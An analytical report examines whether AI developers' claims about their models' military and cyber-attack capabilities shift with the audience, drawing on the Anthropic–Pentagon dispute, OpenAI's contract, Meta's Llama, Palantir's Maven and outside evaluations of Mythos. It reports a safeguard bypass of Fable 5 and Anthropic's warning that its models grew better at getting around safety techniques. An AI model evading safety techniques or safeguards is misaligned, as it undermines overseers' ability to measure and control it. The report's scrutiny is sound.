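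Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked more directly at whether people believe their own biased claims. They asked participants to value a company, assigning some to the buyer's side and some to the seller's. Those on the seller's side tended to give higher values. The researchers also asked for private estimates and paid participants for accuracy, which gave anyone who had only been arguing for a client a reason to say what they actually believed.

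Participants' private estimates still leaned toward the side they had been given. Because the public and private judgments matched, Moore and his co-authors conclude that participants believed their biased assessments. If the same is true of AI developers, a company's sincerity is poor evidence that its estimates are sound, and rewarding accuracy may not be enough to correct them.

Neither experiment shows that a tiny share of revenue would bias a large company. The sums were small, but they were all the participants could earn from the task, whereas an engineer at Anthropic earns nearly the same whether or not the Pentagon renews a contract. A company can also repeat a test and have colleagues check the result, which the participants couldn't do. However, the participants were on one side for only an afternoon, and an engineer's bias could grow over years of working for the same side.

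The results may even support the fourth view. If people become biased as soon as they join a side, staff at an AI developer are already on one, because they want their company to do well. Without military customers, the company would still have civilian sales and investors, and its staff would still be loyal to it. Defense revenue would add to their bias only if it gave them another reason to prefer one answer about military uplift, for instance by making them feel they were also working for the Pentagon.

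Both experiments also gave each participant a single interest. The person playing the motorcyclist always gained from a higher award, and the person on the buyer's side always wanted a lower value. But an AI developer's staff may want a high estimate of uplift for the army and a low one for the regulator. These two interests might cancel out and leave the estimate about right, or the larger one might bias it. Staff might also sincerely believe a higher estimate when writing a proposal for the army and a lower one a week later when filling in a form for the regulator.

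## Do developers' claims about military use change with the audience?

A simple way to test whether a company's claims depend on the audience is to compare what it tells different people about the same product. Companies brief armies and regulators in private, so until recently there was little to compare. In 2026 a lawsuit, a share offering and a request for contract documents made some of those statements public. A difference between two statements doesn't by itself show bias, because the company may be describing two different tasks.

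### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the military's internal AI portal. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its limits on military use with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

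On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to apply the supply-chain label and said he might also use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the government announced the label and the bans on doing business with the company. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

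Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on almost all its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic under the other law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

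The courts therefore disagree about why Anthropic was punished. Under the California court's reading, a developer can lose business by publicly explaining what its model shouldn't do, whereas the appeals court's reading suggests Anthropic could have said the same things and kept its contracts by signing.

### What Anthropic said about Claude's abilities

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) the day before the deadline. He wrote that the Pentagon and other agencies used Claude extensively for "mission-critical applications", including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He also wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

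These claims don't conflict, because in most of the work Amodei listed, people can check what the model produces. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes in every 1,000 targets it proposes, and analysts who review the list catch all but two. If the army can tolerate up to five mistakes, the model is useful to the analysts but unfit to control a weapon alone, since all 20 would then get through.

Neither claim measures uplift, however. "Mission-critical" describes how important the work is, not how much Claude adds to it. Military planners could use Claude on a vital operation and save only a few minutes. "Not reliable enough" doesn't specify an error rate or what rate would be acceptable.

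Amodei had already told the Pentagon much the same thing in private. He began exchanging emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in December 2025. The California court found that he had explained in these emails that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous warfare. In January he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

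Amodei mentioned Claude's weaknesses to the buyer as well as to the public. If Anthropic had been adjusting its claims to its audience, he would probably have only praised Claude to the buyer, so this is good evidence that the public statement wasn't just for show. It doesn't show that the estimate was accurate. Anthropic also objected to some military uses on principle, and it had a motive to understate Claude's reliability because a general may find a technical objection easier to accept than a moral one.

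Parts of Amodei's statement make that explanation less likely. He called partly autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. A company that wanted a polite way to avoid autonomous weapons would be unlikely to offer to help develop them.

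The Intercept found that all four of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers, including Anthropic's, listed "autonomous systems" among the areas for which the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and war at the University of Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the limits the companies later announced. But an autonomous system could be a supply truck rather than a weapon, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic's contracts had never included fully autonomous weapons.

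Admitting that a model is unreliable can hurt a developer in court as well as lose it a sale. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May 2026, two of the three appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI was a good reason for the Pentagon to treat Anthropic as a risk. One of them, Gregory Katsas, said that "the model is still unpredictable". In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. A developer that watched both cases could conclude that it is safer to let others find a model's weaknesses than to disclose them.

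The Pentagon's claims about Claude changed even faster. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it. Three days later, Trump told the public, "We don't need it." On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials had bargaining reasons both to praise Claude and to dismiss it, which matters because a buyer's praise is often the best evidence outsiders have of a model's military value.

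### What Anthropic told customers, judges and investors

Anthropic's claims about the damage from the label did vary with the audience. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label did not affect the "vast majority" of them, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Four days later, Anthropic sued and told the California court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

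Both claims could be true. Customers needed to know what the label legally required of them, while the court needed to know what customers might do out of fear. Hegseth's ban on contractors had also gone much further than the formal label. But the company emphasized the small effect to customers who might leave and the large effect to judges who could suspend the label. The claims were about lost sales, but a developer could be just as selective with test results on military uplift.

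Investors heard the most alarming claims. Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or let it act with great autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages dealt with threats to the business. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline".

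These warnings could help sell shares by making the technology sound powerful. But investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to include even unlikely risks. Anthropic's leaders had also given similar warnings elsewhere for years. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so the company wasn't telling investors about a danger it denied to everyone else.

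In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its stance on safety could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It also described the Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on exports of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company disabled both models for all customers until officials lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

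During that episode, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the export control, Fortune (2026) reported. A record of what they told officials about the models' abilities would be better evidence of bias than the prospectus, because those officials could lift the restriction and it was costing the company sales.

| Date | Anthropic's claim | Audience | What it stood to gain |
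|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Claude can't reliably carry out autonomous warfare | Pentagon officials, in private | A contract that kept its limits |
| 26 February 2026 | Claude does mission-critical work, but AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons | The Pentagon, the public and its own staff | The same contract, and support for its refusal |
| 5 March 2026 | The label doesn't affect most customers | Customers | Their continued business |
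| March 2026 | The government's actions could cost billions of dollars | A court | An order suspending them |
| October 2026 | AI could be catastrophic if people turn it into a weapon | Investors | Money for its shares, and protection from lawsuits |

Anthropic's claims about autonomous weapons stayed the same in private and in public, even though insisting on the limits put its Pentagon contract at risk. Its claims about lost revenue changed most clearly, and each version helped the company with its audience.

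### Meta and Llama

Meta's statements in November 2024 look more like claims adjusted to their audience. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and on 1 November Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a chatbot for military use on one of them. Meta replied that a single outdated version of Llama was irrelevant to the competition between the United States and China, given how much China was already investing in AI. Three days later, Meta announced that American defense and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, could use Llama, whose terms had until then banned military uses.

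Meta was talking about different models. The Chinese researchers had used a small version of Llama 2, which was more than a year old, while the American agencies could use newer and larger Llama models. An old model might add almost nothing to what China's own models could do, even if the latest one helped the Pentagon a great deal.

But Chinese researchers could download the newer models too, and might get as much help from them as American planners did. Calling the old model irrelevant addressed the question about that chatbot, but not the question of how the latest Llama might help China's military.

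Defense revenue doesn't explain the first statement well. Llama was free to download, and much of the American military's work with such models still seemed to be small projects and tests, as Fortune (2024) reported that month. Meta had more to lose from the restrictions on open releases that officials in Washington had been debating. The offer to the Pentagon helped Meta in that debate by letting it present open models as an asset to the United States.

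Meta has since moved further into defense. In May 2025 it announced plans to develop headsets for soldiers with the weapons maker Anduril, and in September it extended its offer of Llama to several allied governments. By July 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) counted it among the major technology companies with defense contracts. If Meta played down a foreign army's use of its models today, it would have defense revenue to protect as well as its freedom to release models.

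### OpenAI's public account and its contract

On 27 February 2026, the day the government cut off Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to work on classified military networks. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions. The company had good reason to reassure the public and its own staff. A week later, protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the Capitol.

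OpenAI's summary rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it quoted is narrower. That language bars the system from independently directing such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it imposes no ban where none of those requires human control. The next sentence sets out how the military must test AI in autonomous systems before using it, which would be unnecessary if the contract banned such uses altogether.

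OpenAI also made the technical argument that its models would run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board. This is sensible for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but less convincing for a weapon with a working data link, because a model in a distant data center could choose the target and send the weapon its coordinates. OpenAI also said it would run its own safeguards on the system and keep staff with security clearances involved.

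Amodei and OpenAI both explained why their models would not control autonomous weapons. Amodei said the models weren't good enough, while OpenAI cited where its models ran. A military buyer who read OpenAI's explanation could still believe that its model would be excellent at choosing targets.

OpenAI also described its engineers differently in public than in its contract. Its public account presented cleared engineers and safety researchers as one of the protections against misuse. According to The Intercept, the amended contract has the engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and lets OpenAI send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The same engineers could do both jobs, but the public account mostly emphasized protection over helping the military get more out of the model, which would increase its military uplift. The contract's section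 on oversight might have clarified how the two roles fit together, but it is blacked out.

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" is harder to interpret. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it comes from a rejected draft, but The Intercept points to a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February. That document indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number as the one containing the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. However, negotiators sometimes change the text without changing the version number, so the signature doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted the phrase.

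If OpenAI's explanation is right, the draft shows what the Pentagon wanted rather than what OpenAI promised. Even if the phrase had stayed in, it wouldn't necessarily contradict the public account. Suppose soldiers send 10,000 requests and the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses 2,000 of them. A military version might refuse only 20, all requests to spy on Americans. It would have a very low refusal rate and still respect one of OpenAI's limits. But readers of the public account would have little idea that the military version helped with 1,980 requests that the consumer version had refused.

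Refusals matter to government buyers. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The appeals court later noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A supplier therefore gains by stressing to the Pentagon that its model will help and to the public that the model is restricted.

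Amodei accused OpenAI of misleading people. In a leaked memo described by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He wrote it within hours of Anthropic losing the Pentagon's business. Outsiders can't check his accusation while the oversight section remains secret. At least one of OpenAI's criticisms of other developers was accurate. OpenAI wrote that they had relied mainly on usage policies, and the court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the military.

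### Palantir, Maven and the Minab school strike

Palantir mostly builds military software around other companies' models. Its Maven system grew out of the Pentagon program that Google left in 2018 and now helps the military find and choose targets. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has made some of the boldest claims about such software. In December 2022 he told a Washington Post columnist that having advanced "algorithmic warfare" systems was like having tactical nuclear weapons against an enemy with only conventional ones. A few weeks later he said Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine.

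Maven's best-known use was at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials cited in press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir responded that there was no evidence its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

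The response to the Minab strike may be correct. If the military's files wrongly listed the school as a target, better software might not have prevented the strike. But in that case, the successful strikes also depended on people and intelligence that Palantir didn't supply, so it can't take most of the credit for them. Karp's earlier claim about Ukraine gave Palantir credit for targeting as a whole, while the response to the Minab strike addressed only whether its software had failed.

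The speed of the campaign also makes Maven's contribution hard to judge. If 500 trained analysts checked the thousand targets in 24 hours, each had two to review and could have been thorough. If only 20 did, each had 50, which left less than half an hour per target even without rest. The number of targets is evidence of high uplift only if the military checked them to its usual standard, and nobody outside the government knows whether it did.

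Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. Asked whether Claude had played any part in the school strike, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he didn't know. He also said that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web (June 2026), in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

Court findings suggest that this answer, though convenient, had a factual basis. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic hands its models to the Pentagon or a contractor and can't see what soldiers type into them. A monitor on the military version scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before using it, partly by comparing its answers with human ones. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests.

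A developer in this position has little direct evidence of how much its model helps in military operations. When Amodei described Claude's work as mission-critical, he probably relied at least partly on what customers had told the company. Anthropic told the court that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Some manufacturers in GAO's Gulf War review also lacked direct evidence and relied on hearsay about their own weapons. Such a company can overstate uplift by repeating its customers' praise, or understate it because the most effective uses are secret and it never hears about them.

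### How the statements fit the four views

Meta played down Llama when a restriction on open models seemed possible, then promoted it to the Pentagon. This fits the view that developers' claims depend on the audience and on how near a restriction is. But Meta probably played down Llama mainly to keep releasing models freely, so this is weak evidence that defense revenue leads developers to understate uplift.

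Anthropic's claims about autonomous weapons don't fit that view well. The company told a paying customer that its product was unfit for a use the customer wanted to be free to pursue. People who think defense revenue is too small to matter can fairly cite this case. It doesn't follow that Anthropic estimates uplift accurately in other areas, such as planning, where an impressive claim would have helped it keep the contract.

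OpenAI seems to have stressed restraint in its public statements and help to the military in its contract, as we would expect if developers' claims change with the audience. Its public account could lead readers to underestimate how much its models add to military power. However, that account was mainly about which uses were permitted, and nobody has published a measurement of how much uplift it left out.

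Palantir provides the best support here for the view that suppliers overstate uplift, because Karp made enormous claims about what such software does in war. The company's caution after the Minab strike also fits the view that developers' claims change with the audience, although any company facing blame for children's deaths would be cautious.

These comparisons probably miss the situations in which companies adjust their claims most. Most of the statements come from public controversies, when executives know that reporters, judges and rivals will examine what they say. Companies have more freedom in a sales presentation to a general or a private meeting with an export official, but the record contains very few of those.

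## Do developers' claims run above or below outside measurements?

Comparing a company's statements with one another can show that they differ, but finding out which is right takes an outside measurement, meaning a test of the model's ability by a body that doesn't sell it. Cyber attack is the best available subject for comparing claims with outside measurements, because developers make specific claims about their models' cyber abilities and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests some of the same models. Armed forces also want to break into enemy networks and protect their own, and Amodei listed cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude.

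A test of missile guidance or air-strike planning would be closer to what most people mean by military power. But comparing a developer's claim with an outside measurement requires a definite claim and a test of the same product, and Amodei's term "mission-critical" is too vague to test.

### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public because it was too good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could use) and developing exploits (working methods of using them). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and only the most skilled humans could do better at finding and exploiting them.

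Anthropic offered Mythos to 11 large organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to this program, called Project Glasswing. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic was giving up sales to the general public, but it still planned to earn money from the model.

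SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a configuration error on 26 March had already exposed a draft announcement, in which Anthropic called Mythos by far its most powerful model and warned that such models could outpace defenders. The draft was written for publication, so it reveals little about what Anthropic's staff believed in private.

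*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's technical evidence. Its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times. It also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

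Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. Of the April claims, this comes closest to being about uplift, but it is an anecdote with no control group.

### The critics' objections

Outsiders couldn't check most of these claims. Carlini and colleagues wrote that describing the flaws would help attackers because more than 99% hadn't been repaired, and they acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. They instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. The hashes will let readers confirm later that Anthropic already had the documents in April, but they don't let readers judge how serious the flaws are.

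VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, searched the public catalog that April and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly attributed to Glasswing. In June, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also rejected the widespread belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

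The secrecy resembles that around Livermore's X-ray laser, but Anthropic, unlike Livermore, set a time limit. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

Another objection, which Quinn recounts in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, was that Anthropic had extrapolated its "thousands" of serious flaws from 198 reports that people had reviewed. Contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those reports. Carlini and colleagues said that if this held for the rest, there would be thousands more serious flaws.

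Later results didn't quite support the claimed rate of agreement between reviewers and Mythos on severity. In May Anthropic reported on 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical and that reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had since assessed. The reviewers found that 165 weren't valid flaws and another 493 were less serious than Mythos had rated them. The remaining 1,094 were confirmed as high or critical, so reviewers agreed with the model's exact rating at most 62% of the time. Mythos overstated the severity of its findings, but Anthropic's claim that it found thousands of serious flaws still looks right. Mythos had rated about 6,200 flaws high or critical, and if 62% of them were confirmed, the total would be nearly 3,900.

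Few of the flaws have been fixed. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November maintainers had received 5,087 reports, acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, though these figures also cover its other models. A few weeks earlier, VulnCheck had pointed out that less than 1% of everything Anthropic said it had found had been fixed. This is a fair complaint about a program meant to secure the world's software, but it is weaker evidence about the model's ability, because many maintainers are busy and a real flaw can wait months for a repair. It matters more that outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidate findings, about one in six.

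### Easier tests and smaller models

The Firefox result was less impressive than the figure of 181 makes it seem. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, examined the longer technical document that Anthropic published with the model. The test used only part of the browser, without the layer of protection that normally contains an attack, and Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws. Mythos succeeded in 72.4% of 250 attempts, five on each of 50 groups of crashes. When Anthropic removed the two flaws that were easiest to exploit, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

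So most of Mythos's 181 successful exploits used the same two flaws. Because of the missing protection, the 72.4% figure also can't be used to estimate how often the model would break into a real browser. But Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to exploit flaws from the same browser, so the comparison still suggests a large improvement. The blog post calls the advantage over earlier models "bupkis", but the evidence doesn't support that.

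In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested much smaller models on the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. Fort works at AISLE, a startup that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, and so had a commercial reason to show that customers don't need Mythos. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, the chunks of text by which developers charge. On a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one small model recovered the whole chain of reasoning and another came close, but most of the rest failed.

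Fort had given the models only the relevant piece of code, whereas Mythos had a whole program to search. He acknowledged that the experiments didn't show small models could find and exploit the flaws by themselves. After a reader's challenge, he also ran six of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one recognized every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a flaw on every run.

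False alarms matter a great deal in a large program. Suppose 10,000 functions contain one serious flaw, and a cheap model always notices it but also wrongly flags one in ten sound functions. Staff would have to check about a thousand false alarms to find the real flaw. Fort answers that a well-designed system around the model can filter these out, and AISLE's record of more than 180 confirmed flaws suggests that this can work. His results show that Anthropic's examples were a poor demonstration of what only Mythos could do, but they don't show that the cheap models are as good as Mythos.

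### What the AI Security Institute measured

AISI had tested Mythos before its release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One kind is "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

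The other tests simulate an attack on a whole network. One, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first exploration to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed to finish the other simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result doesn't show whether it could have attacked the equipment.

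The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and Mythos started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI expected Mythos to score higher with more computing power.

Quinn described these results as falling short of the scenario Anthropic had implied. They may have fallen short of the public announcement, but not of Anthropic's technical document. In that document, as quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic also limited its claim to small networks with weak security and disclosed a failure on a simulation of industrial equipment. How a developer's claims compare with an outside test therefore depends on which of the developer's documents is used.

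The first results were also too low for the model that Anthropic's partners were using, because AISI had tested an early version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, which AISI received later, finished both simulations. The table also includes GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within weeks of the Mythos announcement.

| Model | The Last Ones, finished attempts | Cooling Tower, finished attempts |
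|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A model that succeeds 45% of the time would fairly often succeed three times in one set of ten attempts and six times in another, so the first simulation alone is weak evidence that the newer version is better. The three successes on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, are more convincing.

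These scores don't measure uplift, because AISI tested the model working alone. An armed group with no hackers would gain enormously if its chance of taking over a weakly defended network rose from zero to three in ten. A military unit whose specialists can already do this in 20 hours would mainly save their time. AISI's simulations couldn't show how much time the model would save against an enemy who is watching the network, which is what a general would care about most.

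### Which of the April claims held up

By June, the research group Epoch AI had enough evidence to review all the public tests it could find. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 of them, most of which measured the ability to write exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

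Anthropic's claim about exploits therefore held up well. One of the tests that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own, but others, including AISI's simulations, were not. Another, ExploitBench, left the usual security protections on, which partly answers the objection to the Firefox test. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic in May, gives the ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting Mythos, so the best-supported claim was also among those that mattered most to the decision.

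The claim about finding flaws is harder to assess. In May, 21 large organizations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 level. Epoch AI also found that the monthly total for the whole public catalog had risen to more than 3.5 times its previous record. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and OpenAI had started a similar program. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

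Users' experiences with Mythos varied. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos was as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. In curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools, but those tools had already checked curl's code, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Schneier's objection is therefore stronger for being about finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

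Anthropic also estimated that it would take another company six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May, less than a month later, that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, but that comparison used AISI's results for the early version of Mythos. If Epoch AI's trend is right, a typical leading model would match the newer version about seven months after April, just inside Anthropic's range, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the lead could also have been half as long.

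In testimony, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, said the abilities of the newest models "remain on trend". AISI and Epoch AI both found that Mythos was well above their trends for cyber attack. The Forum's statement is easier to defend for software work in general. AISI calculates that the length of software task models can complete doubles every 4.2 months without Mythos in the data and every 4 months with it. Still, the Forum's description to officials was calmer than Anthropic's to the public, and on cyber attack it was further from the outside measurements.

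### The export controls in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had switched both models off for everyone because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality. Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

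Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, said the flaws that Fable 5 had revealed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported on 30 June that three less capable models had found the same flaws. It also said that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

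The government's account was very different. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If that was true, anyone who knew the workaround could have had something close to Mythos 5.

*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives outside Anthropic supported it in a letter calling the disputed ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding. Some signatories may have wanted the models back for their own work. Analysts quoted by Roytburg also noted that Amazon sells competing models, so it may have had a reason to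 welcome Anthropic's trouble, although it stood to lose as an investor.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained an additional safeguard, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The researchers' agreement is useful support because their center belongs to the department that imposed the controls, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it.

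OpenAI was also affected when the administration asked it in late June to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a preview, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Officials were evidently worried about the whole class of models, so Anthropic's dramatic claims in April can't be the only reason Anthropic was restricted.

### Whether the April and June claims conflict

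Anthropic's April claims were about everything the Mythos model could do, while its June claims were about what one bypass had brought out of Fable 5. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that Anthropic called its technology dangerous when that was good publicity and harmless when the government intervened. Suppose the underlying model can exploit 100 flaws that no other model can, and the safeguards block all of them. If a bypass then lets users exploit three flaws that eight other models can also exploit, the model is still as powerful as Anthropic said, but the bypass gives users no ability they couldn't get from those other models. Anthropic also kept to its larger claim in June, describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model in the same post that played down the bypass.

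Anthropic's argument is weakest where it infers what the bypass could reveal from what it had revealed. Researchers who want to prove that a safeguard can fail may stop after one easy example. Even if other models can reproduce that example, the same technique might have worked on harder problems. Fox Business's account implies that it would have, and Anthropic's implies that it wouldn't. An outside body could have settled this by trying the bypass on tasks that only Mythos could do, but the evidence either side had made public at the time included no such result.

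Anthropic changed the baseline it emphasized between April and June, though both comparisons are legitimate. In April it stressed how far Mythos had outdone Anthropic's earlier models, which made Mythos look exceptional, and left it to Fort to try the publicized flaws on other companies' models. In June, within hours of the government's order, Anthropic itself made a comparison with other companies' models, which made the bypass look ordinary. Its argument was then much the same as the one skeptics had used against it, that cheaper models could find these flaws too.

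This fits the view that developers' claims depend on the audience and on how close a restriction is. In June, a restriction was already stopping all sales of Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic had an obvious reason to run that comparison, but the comparison may still have been correct, so the June claim was not necessarily an understatement.

### Defense revenue as a cause

The Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic on 27 February, more than five weeks before the company announced Mythos. Carlini and colleagues describe about a month of testing, so most of the work behind the April claims probably took place after that move. Anthropic is very unlikely to have made those claims to protect its Pentagon contracts, because the government was already cutting them off.

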